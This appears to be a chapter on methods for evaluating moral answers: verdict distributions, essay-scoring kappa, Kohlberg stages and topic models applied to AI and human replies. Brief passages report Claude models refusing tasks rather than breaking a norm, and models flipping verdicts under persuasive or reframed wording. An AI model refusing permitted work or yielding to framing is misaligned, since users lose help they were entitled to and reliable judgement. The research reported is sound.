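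One answer doesn't show how a model's verdicts are distributed, so evaluators have to ask the same question repeatedly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collects as many model verdicts on each dilemma as there are human ones, then measures the difference between the shares of model and human verdicts that call the act acceptable. With two categories, this difference equals the total variation distance. Variation between repeated answers may be mere randomness, as Sauter and Schirmer suspect it was for some models that often seemed undecided. Claude 4.5 and GPT models had the opposite fault, with verdicts that came close to an even split much less often than people's did.

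An advice product that matched the split in public opinion would tell 40 of every 100 borrowers in the same situation to keep quiet, chosen at random. An answer that explained both views would serve them better, but it wouldn't fit into a verdict category.

### The best achievable score

A system that knew public opinion perfectly would still lose marks when only a few people vote. If a population is split 60–40, a majority of five randomly drawn raters will choose the less popular verdict 32% of the time, so a system that always picked the more popular verdict would score 68% on such questions. Half of the stories in *Scruples* have eight verdicts or fewer.

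Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the highest score anyone could expect. They imagined an oracle that knows the probability of each verdict for every story but not which votes people cast. To estimate its score, they first fitted a curve (a Dirichlet distribution) that describes how common close and lopsided splits are across the whole collection. They then combined this curve with the votes on each story to find which true splits are plausible, since a 3–2 vote could come from many splits while a 500–0 vote leaves little doubt. Their estimate, called BEST, is the oracle's average score over these plausible splits.

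The Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?* gives an example with two questions, where the votes were 3–2 and 0–5. The estimated best accuracy is 76%, mostly because the 3–2 vote may have differed from the majority view in the wider population. In simulations, the estimates were within about 3% of the oracle's true score.

For the stories in *Scruples*, BEST was an F1 of 0.71, averaged over the five verdicts, while people scored 0.49 and the best model 0.31. The human score would have been a misleadingly low target, since one person's verdict can't show how a community divides. On the simpler task of choosing the less ethical of two briefly described actions, BEST was 0.85, while people scored 0.80 and the best model 0.78. Lourie and colleagues infer that the models struggled more with complicated stories than with basic moral judgements. The models date from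 2018 and 2019, so these gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

Training on soft labels, which give the full distribution of votes instead of only the majority label, also helped. It raised one model's F1 on the stories from 0.28 to 0.35. A prediction of 50% is still ambiguous, because it can reflect either confidence that people are evenly split or uncertainty about which side a community that agrees would take. Lourie and colleagues separated the two cases by having some models predict a range of possible splits instead of a single one.

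### How easily verdicts change

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how stable models' verdicts are, using 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. A language model wrote 11 altered versions of each dilemma that kept the central conflict, and four other models judged every version. The researchers compared each verdict with the one the same model gave most often when it judged the original three times.

| Alteration | Example | Verdicts that changed |
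|---|---|---|
| None | Asking again | 8.3% |
| Surface detail | Adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding that everyone supports the narrator | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

Surface edits changed no more verdicts than asking the same question again did. Some of the changes after persuasion may be reasonable, since a narrator who admits to having reacted this way before has supplied new evidence. Others are harder to defend. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

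Point of view had the largest effect, even though a third-person retelling that changes only the grammar should matter least. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly alter how responsible or distant the people seem, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake.

They also varied the format of the question. On unaltered dilemmas, 22.8% of verdicts changed when models were asked for the explanation before the verdict, and 22.5% changed when the instructions were moved to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task. When models received only the story and could reply freely, 55.0% changed. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the free replies gave no verdict.

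Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than content. Their figures don't fully support this, because they tested formats on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. That sample had fewer "other party at fault" verdicts, which were the most stable, so we would expect more changes. Some of the 55.0% must also come from the difficulty of sorting free replies. The fall in blame for the narrator is stronger evidence of a real effect, since people mostly agreed on whether a reply blamed the narrator. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, an evaluator who wants to know what advice borrowers will receive should let the system answer as it would answer them, then sort the replies.

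### Voting on an answer's leaning

*Philosophy Bench* (Brady and Mandel, 2026) classifies what AI agents do as well as what they recommend. Each of its 100 scenarios gives an agent simulated tools, such as a customer database, and a task in which the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. In one scenario, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline.

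For each scenario, Brady and Mandel wrote descriptions of three to five possible responses. A response scores +1 if it breaks the rule for the sake of the outcome, −1 if it keeps the rule despite a worse outcome, and 0 if it is a compromise that both theories could accept. Three AI judges from different developers read a record of the agent's actions and choose the description that fits best, and the majority decides. The judges don't see the scores, since seeing them might influence their choice, but AI judges can have other biases. Refusals, evasions and incompetent responses count as "botched" and are left out of the average.

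Suppose an agent botches 20 of 100 scenarios, keeps the rule in 50, compromises in 10 and breaks the rule in 20. Its average over the other 80 is (20 − 50) / 80, or −0.375. Brady and Mandel also multiply the average by the share of scenarios that the agent didn't botch, which gives −0.30. This keeps an agent from appearing strongly principled just because it refuses the hard cases. But it also moves agents that often refuse towards 0, the score for compromise, so readers need the botch rate as well.

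The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 gave the most weight to outcomes. Claude models often refused a task rather than break a norm. Such a refusal may be what the rule requires, or the model may have failed to look for an honest way to do the task. How the judges classify these refusals affects how principled Claude appears. The scores measure whether an agent tends to favor rules or outcomes, not whether its choices were right, since breaking a rule is sometimes justified.

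### Answers that don't fit

An open-ended answer to the loan question could be a refusal ("I can't advise on family matters"), a request for information ("How much do you owe?"), a hedge ("Either choice is defensible") or a rejection of the two options ("Ask him whether he would like the money back or would rather call it a gift"). A system that must choose between "remind him" and "keep quiet" can't give any of these answers.

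How the evaluator handles such answers can decide the result. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 42 favor reminding the brother, 28 favor keeping quiet and 30 don't fit either category. Dropping the 30 produces a 60–40 majority for reminding him. Counting every answer that doesn't tell the borrower to speak up as "keep quiet" produces a 58–42 majority for keeping quiet. The evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting all three numbers and the range of results they allow. If the 30 had been forced to choose, support for reminding him could have been anywhere from 42% to 72%.

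Technical failures belong in a separate group because they aren't evidence of a system's moral views. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has separate codes for refusals, missing responses and responses in an invalid format. Separating refusals from technical failures can matter even when few answers are missing overall. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* attributes its unusable answers mainly to technical errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave usable answers more than 99% of the time when asked whether reporting a crime was right or whether people would do it, but only 82% of the time when asked whether it would do so itself. Random technical errors should have affected all three questions about equally, so the unusable answers to the third may have been objections to the question.

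Sorting can discard useful information even when an answer fits a category. Answer R counts as "remind him", just like Reference A, but it also suggests asking for time to pay, which may matter more to a borrower who is short of money. Evaluators can keep this information by recording the verdict, any conditions and the type of reply separately. For R, the entries would be "remind him", "ask for time" and "direct answer". For "How much do you owe?", the verdict would be blank and the type would be "asks for information", which evaluators of an advice product might reasonably count in the answer's favour.

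## Predicting a score

Sorting answers shows what they recommend but not how well they are argued, and an ethics teacher with 500 essays needs a mark for each one. Programs have predicted marks for exam essays since Project Essay Grade in the 1960s. The same method can score answers to moral questions if people have already marked enough of them.

### Learning from marked essays

The evaluator turns each marked essay into numbers and fits a formula that predicts the mark from those numbers. Early systems used features their designers chose by hand, such as length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*). The standard approach today is to train a language model such as BERT further on the marked essays, so that it finds useful features itself.

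One feature is enough to show how the fitting works. Suppose four answers to the loan question have 10, 20, 30 and 40 words, and a teacher gave them 1, 3, 4 and 4 points out of 5. The usual method picks the line with the smallest total squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual marks:

predicted mark = 0.5 + 0.1 × number of words

Its predictions are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Each is half a point off, and every other straight line has a larger total squared error.

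The line can now be used to predict marks for answers the teacher has never seen. Answer R has 27 words and gets 3.2. Answers P and Q have nine words each, so both get 1.4 although they give opposite advice. Adding 13 words about the weather to R would raise its mark to 4.5. Real systems use far more information than length, but they can make the same kind of mistake if length and marks are correlated in the training essays.

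Evaluators have to test the formula on essays it wasn't fitted to, since a flexible model can memorise the marks. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, split the essays on each question into five parts, trained a model on four and predicted the marks in the fifth, then repeated this until every essay had a predicted mark. This tests how well the model marks new answers to a familiar question. To test it on a new question, evaluators have to leave all the essays on that question out of the training data.

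For most of the method's history, training has required hundreds or thousands of marked essays for each question, as Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*. A course that set the loan question to 60 students a year would take more than eight years to collect 500 essays.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Counting exact matches between predicted and human marks would treat a near miss like a gross error. Researchers therefore mostly report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each error by the square of its size:

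κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got mark *i* from the human rater and mark *j* from the program. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each uses each mark, and *N* is the number of marks on the scale. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) gives the example of an essay that deserves a 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, where predicting 0 carries 36 times the penalty of predicting 5.

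Suppose a rater and a program each mark ten answers to the loan question from 1 to 3.

| | Program: 1 | Program: 2 | Program: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rater: 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater: 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

An error of one point has a weight of 1/4 and an error of two points a weight of 1. The program makes four one-point errors, so the observed penalty is 4 × 1/4 = 1. We would expect 4.8 one-point errors and 1.8 two-point errors by chance, for a penalty of 4.8 × 1/4 + 1.8 = 3. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

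Another program with the same totals might match the rater on seven answers instead of six, but be off by one point on two answers and by two points on the other. Its penalty would be 1.5 and its kappa only 0.50.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows the convention that a value from 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". According to the paper, the measure depends on how the scores are distributed, and its fixed penalty may not fit the meaning of the marks. If 2 means "indefensible" and 3 means "defensible", confusing them is worse than confusing 4 with 5, but the measure penalizes both errors equally.

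### What essay scorers learn

Trained programs now agree with human markers about as well as the markers agree with each other. On ASAP, a public collection of school essays on eight questions, Uto's BERT model had an average kappa of 0.752, compared with 0.754 between two human raters. A stronger system reached 0.817, though with slightly different target scores. A program can agree with the raters' average better than the raters agree with each other because averaging cancels some of their individual errors. Uto estimates that a perfect program would reach 0.926.

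That estimate assumes that each rater's mark is the essay's true score plus a random error. This is plausible for grammar but not for contested questions, where raters can differ consistently. On those questions, the "true score" is only the average opinion of the kind of people who did the marking.

Programs can also agree with raters for poor reasons, the most familiar being that they reward length. Kucia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and word counts in ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of school essays, so length statistically accounts for about half the variation in marks. On a sample of the original ASAP essays, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues found that a baseline using only length had a kappa of 0.523. This was well below the 0.769 between human raters, but above the 0.388 of the best small language model they tested without training it on marked essays.

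Longer essays may deserve some of this advantage, because answers that cover more of the required points also tend to be longer, as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found with AI judges. The evaluator can test whether length alone raises scores by adding irrelevant sentences to some answers and scoring them again.

Vocabulary and sentence structure also predict a large part of the scores. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained models to mark essays by pupils in grades 6 and 8, with kappas of about 0.78 to 0.89. They found that 61 simple features accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in the models' scores. Features of vocabulary and ideas mattered more for the expression mark, and features of sentence structure mattered more for the mark for conventions such as grammar, but the two marks shared 75% to 90% of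 their 20 most important features.

Some of these features are crude. One counts a word as sophisticated if it appears on a list or has more than eight letters. Two of the three words in "Repayment is obligatory" qualify, while Answer R, which weighs need against ownership, has no word longer than eight letters. Hemenway and Wolfe caution that reproducing a model's scores from such features doesn't show that the model computes them that way. But because simple measurements of the text can predict the scores closely, a high kappa alone is weak evidence that a model follows arguments.

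Older experiments gave more direct reasons for doubt. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) found that adding false statements to essays raised their scores. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found that the scoring models it tested treated an essay as a bag of words instead of a connected text. Newer models may do better, but evaluators should check them with planted flaws, as they would check raters.

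It is also unclear how far success with school essays carries over to ethics, because much of the research reuses the same few sets of questions. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), for example, pooled 890 results for language models that scored children's short answers to the same ten questions.

### Scoring moral reasoning by stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed the best-known scheme for scoring moral reasoning. In his most famous dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Interviewers ask what Heinz should do and why, and scorers then assign the reasons, not the verdict, to a stage of moral development. The rating guide in *EMNLP* (2025), a study of language models that play the role of teachers, describes six stages:

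| Stage | Main concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment |
| 2 | Personal gain |
| 3 | Approval and relationships |
| 4 | Law and social order |
| 5 | Fair social agreements |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice and dignity |

"Tell him, or he'll be furious when he finds out" would probably count as stage 1, and "Tell him, because silence would come between you" as stage 3.

The Defining Issues Test makes scoring easier by avoiding free text. As *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) explains, people rank prewritten statements by importance, and their score depends on the stages of the statements they rank highest. A program can calculate this score without interpreting any text, but the score shows only which reasons people recognise as important, not whether they could have produced them.

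Language models can automatically score free text as well. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, a model reads each answer to one of six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and returns a stage, its confidence and a written justification. For borderline answers, it also records a second stage. Recording both stages is better than averaging them, because an answer with one reason from stage 3 and one from stage 5 would average to stage 4, the law-and-order stage, even though the answer never mentions law and order.

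A stage measures quality only if higher stages are better. Kohlberg thought reasoning became more sophisticated as people moved up, but critics such as the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that the theory undervalues care and relationships. Someone who argues carefully from love for a brother could score lower than someone who recites a principle about contracts. An evaluator who uses the stages takes a side on which reasons matter most, which is one of the things people disagree about in contested questions.

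Examiners of student ethics essays can mark how well a student understands the case, avoids contradictions and answers objections, which gives a program a less partisan target to predict. A department that trained a program on these marks should keep a separate mark for each criterion, since a single overall mark makes it harder to see whether the examiner's own verdict influenced it. The department could then test the program with pairs of equally good essays on opposite sides. If essays that favour reminding the brother consistently score higher, the program has learned the examiners' opinion along with their standards.

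### Training an evaluator of moral derivations

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, trained a program to judge one step in moral reasoning, the move from an abstract value to a precept for a particular case. They had language models write 40 scenarios and, for each, derive a precept from each of five values, giving 200 derivations. Human judges with at least graduate-level education rated each one from 1 (unconvincing) to 4 (convincing), or marked the value as irrelevant.

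In one scenario, Clara learns that her father has been running a scam on elderly people. The derivation from fairness to holding exploiters accountable got a 4. The derivation from loyalty to the precept that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice got a 1. That precept limits loyalty but doesn't specify what loyalty requires. Someone who thinks real loyalty includes confronting a parent might have scored it higher, so even this narrow task leaves room for moral disagreement. Still, the judges agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68.

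The trained evaluators did badly on the full scale. Galatolo and colleagues tried seven sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the best matched the human rating only 33.75% of the time. Of the 200 derivations in the whole collection, 71 were rated 4, so a program that always answered "4" would have been right 35.5% of the time. The test set may have had a different mix of ratings, but the comparison suggests the evaluators had learned very little about the finer distinctions.

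Galatolo and colleagues then reduced the ratings to two classes, counting 3 or more as correct. The model with 3 billion parameters reached 75%, the best of seven test results, so they chose it to grade other models' derivations. The 75% is a modest success, because always answering "correct" would be right for 58.5% of the collection, or 71% without the irrelevant cases. It may also be partly luck, as the best of several noisy results tends to be.

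An evaluator that is wrong a quarter of the time makes better and worse systems look more alike. Suppose 80% of one system's derivations are sound and 60% of another's are, and the evaluator misjudges 25% of the sound derivations and 25% of the unsound ones. It will pass 65% of the better system's derivations (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) and 55% of the other's, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

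### When the average hides a split

Most training data for essay scoring combine several raters' marks into one number, usually an average or a sum. On a contested question, this can discard the most important information. Suppose four people rate two pieces of advice about the loan on a scale of 1 to 5. Two of them put honesty first, and the other two put the borrower's need first.

| Advice | Honesty-first raters | Need-first raters | Average | Standard deviation |
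|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep quiet, you need the money." | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "Do whatever feels right." | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

People are divided over the advice to keep quiet and are lukewarm about the other answer, but a program trained on the average ratings learns that the two answers are equally good. Training on the individual ratings wouldn't help if the program still had to predict one number by minimising squared error. For ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, the best prediction is 3, a rating that nobody gave. Its average squared error is 4, compared with 8 for a prediction of 1 or 5.

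One remedy is to predict the standard deviation as well as the average. This would flag the advice to keep quiet as divisive. However, it wouldn't show who likes the advice, and careless raters also increase the standard deviation. Predicting a separate score for each group of raters is more informative. The evaluator could group raters by the verdict they gave before reading any answers. Groups based on age or nationality may hide the split again if each contains both people who put honesty first and people who put need first.

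Both remedies need many more ratings. Essay collections often have only two raters per essay. If a population is evenly split between scores of 1 and 5, two randomly chosen raters will agree half the time, which makes a divisive answer look uncontroversial.

Galatolo and colleagues' instructions allow judges about four minutes for five derivations, or 48 seconds each. At that speed, two ratings for each of 500 answers would take about 13 hours, and ten ratings per answer from each of two groups would take about 133 hours.

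Prompting a language model for ratings may not be a reliable way to predict a score. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* found only a weak relationship between the spread of models' ratings and the spread of people's. Those ratings concerned how strongly words relate to perception and action, so the results for moral ratings could differ.

### Correlation is not agreement

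Evaluators often report the correlation between predicted and human scores, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line but not whether they are equal. If people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a program gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every predicted score is one point too high.

Quadratic weighted kappa does penalise this error. Uto uses an approximation that shows how:

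κ ≈ *r* × 2*σ*ₚ*σ*ₕ / (*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₕ² + (*μ*ₚ − *μ*ₕ)²)

Here *r* is the correlation, *σ*ₚ and *σ*ₕ are the standard deviations of the program's and the people's scores, and *μ*ₚ and *μ*ₕ are their averages. In the example, both variances are 1.25 and the averages differ by 1, so kappa is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. By the usual convention that is "substantial" agreement, even though none of the program's scores match the people's. If people had given only 3s and 4s in equal numbers, the same one-point error would have given a kappa of 0.33. Evaluators should therefore also report the average error and the share of exact matches.

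A constant error is harmless when the evaluator only wants to rank answers, but it matters when scores have a fixed meaning. For example, if a developer releases only advice rated 4 or higher, a program that scores one point too high will let through advice that people would rate 3. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such errors from a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for them, which takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

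Matthew Grizzard and colleagues argued in the journal *Scientific Reports* against relying on correlation to evaluate predicted moral ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how they asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too favourably and bad ones too harshly.

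The models also gave few distinct scores. One gave only nine different values across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages had 57. Averaging may explain part of this difference, since the average of many whole-number ratings can take many values between whole numbers. The repeated scores are a more serious fault than the exaggeration, because an evaluator could correct exaggerated scores by rescaling them, but rescaling can't separate two situations that got the same score. Both models are old, and newer ones may predict better.

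## Finding themes across many answers

Topic modelling finds themes in a set of answers and estimates how common each one is. It doesn't need a list of categories, as sorting does, or answers that people have already marked, as predicting scores does. This makes it useful to a survey researcher with 5,000 replies to the loan question, who may have neither and may not know which considerations people raise.

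### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. It treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities and an answer as a mixture of topics. A topic about honesty might give the word "honest" a probability of 0.20, while a topic about need gives it 0.01. LDA assumes that people write each word in two random steps, picking a topic from the answer's mixture and then a word from that topic. The probability that a word in answer *d* is *w* is therefore

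P(*w* | *d*) = Σ *θ*(*d*, *k*) × *φ*(*k*, *w*)

Here *θ* is the share of topic *k* in the answer, *φ* is the probability of the word in that topic, and the sum runs over all topics. In an answer that is 75% honesty and 25% need, the probability of "honest" is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.15.

Nobody writes like this, but the assumption lets a program work backwards from words to topics. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program assigns every word in every answer to a topic at random. It then revisits the words one at a time and picks a new topic for each, with probabilities proportional to

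(*n*(*d*, *k*) + *α*) × (*n*(*k*, *w*) + *β*) / (*n*(*k*) + *Vβ*)

The first count is how many other words in the answer belong to topic *k*. The second is how many other copies of the same word belong to topic *k* across the whole collection. The third is the total number of words in the topic. *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The researcher sets *α* and *β*. A small *α* favours answers with few topics, and a small *β* favours topics with few words.

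Suppose an answer contains "owe" and four other words, three of them in topic 1 and one in topic 2. Elsewhere, "owe" belongs to topic 1 in 40 places and to topic 2 in ten, and the two topics are equally large. If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.01, the odds are 3.1 × 40.01 to 1.1 × 10.01, so the program assigns "owe" to topic 1 with a probability of 92%. After the program has repeated this step many times for every word, words that often appear in the same answers tend to share a topic. The program then lists each topic's most probable words, and a person reads them and names the topic.

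### Short survey answers

LDA learns from words that occur together, so short answers contain little for it to learn from. Pietsch and Lessmann (2018), in *Topic Modeling for Analyzing Open-Ended Survey Responses*, tested it on 7,743 replies from software developers about why they would recommend a platform. After cleaning, the replies averaged 5.5 words. Staff at a market research company had already sorted about 5,000 of them into nine categories, such as usability and documentation.

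Pietsch and Lessmann compared LDA with three methods designed for short texts. The biterm topic model learns from pairs of words, which it pools across the whole collection. "Great customer service", for example, contains three pairs. The word network topic model builds an artificial document for each word from all the words that appear near it anywhere in the collection. The third method uses information about word meanings from large outside collections of text.

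None of the methods reproduced the human sorting of individual replies well. When Pietsch and Lessmann used the topics to predict the human categories, the best average F1 was 0.55. Common categories were easier to predict than rare ones. The word network model reached an F1 of 0.79 for usability, which 30% of replies mentioned, but only 0.54 for login, which 5% mentioned.

The overall picture was more accurate. A word network model with 20 topics covered all nine categories and ranked them in roughly the right order. The company's experts considered this more important than sorting each reply correctly. A biterm model with ten topics missed three categories, including one that 16% of replies mentioned. The two models used different methods, so the extra topics may not explain the whole improvement. Still, Pietsch and Lessmann sensibly advise starting with many topics, discarding the meaningless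 ones and merging the rest where necessary.

### Relating themes to who is answering

LDA ignores who wrote each answer. The structural topic model, which Roberts, Stewart and colleagues (2014) apply to surveys in *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses*, includes this information. It allows a writer's characteristics to affect how much they write about a topic and which words they use for it. For the amount, it replaces LDA's starting assumption about topic mixtures with a regression:

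*θ*(*d*) ~ LogisticNormal(*X*(*d*)*γ*, Σ)

*X* contains facts about the writer, such as age or political party, and *γ* contains the effect of each fact on each topic. Σ allows some topics to occur together more often than others.

In one experiment, researchers encouraged some people to worry about immigration and others just to think about it, then asked both groups to write down their thoughts. A topic about crime, welfare and jobs took up 28 percentage points more of the first group's answers than of the second's. The same method could show whether people who have lent money write more about honesty than people who have borrowed it, and whether raising the loan from $20 to $20,000 changes the reasons people give.

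However, rare considerations can disappear. When a US election survey asked about the country's most important problem, human coders put one reply in a category for China. The structural topic model had no topic for China, even with 60 topics. If only one reply to the loan question pointed out that the money also belongs to the brother's wife, that point would probably disappear too.

### Embeddings and AI coders

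Newer methods often group embeddings instead of counting words. One of the simplest, k-means, places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of texts, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance. It leaves isolated texts out of the groups.

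Embedding-based methods can put "be honest" and "tell the truth" in the same group even if no answer contains both phrases. But they usually put each text in only one group, which doesn't suit Answer R because it mentions need, ownership and trust. One solution is to have a language model list the considerations in each answer, then group them.

Once researchers have a list of themes, they can also ask a language model to sort the answers. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 5,072 German replies about why people take part in a survey. Two human experts had sorted the replies into 22 categories, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.91. Only GPT-4o matched the human coding satisfactorily, and only after extra training on replies that people had coded. The other two models didn't get this training. All three date from 2024, so newer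 models may do well without it.

Without the extra training, the models made more mistakes in some categories than in others, which distorted the overall results. Suppose 50 answers to the loan question mainly discuss honesty and 50 mainly discuss need. If a model recognises 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, it will count 45 and 30, so honesty will appear to lead 60% to 40%.

### Themes in everyday dilemmas

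In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) applied LDA to posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They found 47 topics they could name, including family, money and communication. These topics describe the questions people ask, but LDA works the same way on answers.

Most posts combined at least two topics. To find unusually common combinations, Nguyen and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

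PMI(*j*, *k*) = log₂ [*p*(*j*, *k*) / (*p*(*j*) × *p*(*k*))]

If 40% of answers to the loan question mention honesty and 20% mention keeping the peace, we would expect 8% to mention both by chance. If 16% do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(16/8) = 1. On Reddit, race and jokes had a high PMI, and that combination seems likely to start arguments.

Knowing a post's topics didn't make it easy to predict who would get the blame. The forum was more likely to blame authors who used more words related to independence when the post was about time and work, but less likely to when it was about communication and money.

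### The values in Claude's answers

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used embeddings to study the values in Claude's answers. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A Claude model then described each value that Claude's replies stated or implied in one to four words, which produced 3,307 distinct values.

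The researchers used k-means and a language model to arrange the values in a hierarchy, and edited the names by hand. The top-level groups were practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, or values about knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The researchers decided in advance to have five top-level groups, so the number isn't a finding.

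The individual values are more informative. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Anthropic later used the list of values to write scenarios that force a choice between two of them, and measured how much twelve leading models disagreed.

Human reviewers accepted the extracted values in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%). This is encouraging, but the reviewers judged lists that Claude had already written, which is an easier test than comparing Claude's lists with independent human ones. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other. They acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own answers, and that a value in a text isn't necessarily one that Claude holds. If a user asks for a prayer, for example, the method may record "religious devotion".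 To protect privacy, the method also discards values that appear in only one or a few conversations.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), merged the 3,307 values into 339 and checked 309,815 newer conversations for each one. It then reduced the results to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and Opus 4.7 towards rigour. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values between conversations.

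### What models stop mentioning

Topics can also show what disappears from models' answers during training. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied generative monoculture, language models' tendency to produce a much narrower range of answers than their training data contains. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, which turns a model into an assistant.

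Researchers asked each model for solutions to climate change, wording the question 64 ways and asking each version 50 times. A language model extracted keywords from the answers. The researchers grouped 12,000 of the keywords with HDBSCAN, then corrected and named the groups by hand. A program gave each remaining keyword the topic of the labelled keywords nearest to it. This produced 48 topics, and the sorting was 89% accurate in a manual check.

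Post-training made renewable energy much more prominent, while social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became less so. For renewable energy in large models, the log-odds ratio was 3.8, which means the odds of mentioning it rose about 45-fold. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as about 45 times more likely, but the probability rises by less. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 10% of its answers, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 45 gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%, about eight times as high.

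Answers to questions about poverty and homelessness showed a similar pattern, with universal basic income becoming more prominent and reform of landlords' practices less so. Under the paper's sample prompt, a model must give the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, which leaves little room for alternatives, so longer answers might show less narrowing. Having models brainstorm first restored some of the variety.

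A narrower range of topics isn't always worse, since post-training also removes toxic suggestions. Peter and colleagues note that their comparison with base models doesn't measure the quality of the topics.

### Adding the side an answer takes

A topic shows what an answer is about but not which side it takes. A theme called "honesty with family" could include both Answer P, which says to be honest with the brother, and Answer Q, which says not to tell him. LDA ignores word order, and text cleaning may remove "not". Embeddings take "not" into account but still tend to place texts on the same subject close together. Likewise, a count of climate topics could include "nuclear power is too slow" as a mention of nuclear power.

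Researchers can fix this by recording each answer's verdict separately and comparing it with the theme. Suppose 100 answers to the loan question produce these results.

| Main theme | Remind him | Keep quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty with family | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| The borrower's need | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Keeping the peace | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Seven of the 45 answers about honesty don't favour telling the brother, perhaps because their authors think honesty doesn't require bringing up a debt he has forgotten. Without the verdicts, a researcher might assume that all 45 favour telling him. Answers about keeping the peace also reach both verdicts, since some people want to avoid an awkward conversation and others a bigger argument later.

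An answer can also mention a consideration only to say that something else outweighs it. Answer R, for example, mentions need but still recommends telling the brother. Researchers should therefore record whether an answer treats each consideration as a reason for or against telling him. In R, need counts against telling him, while ownership and trust count in favour.

Huang and colleagues similarly labelled whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values. It strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Reviewers accepted 90.0% of these labels, which were less reliable than the lists of values. The labels overstated how often Claude strongly supported the user's view when the user asked for persuasive writing.

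### How the researcher's choices change the themes

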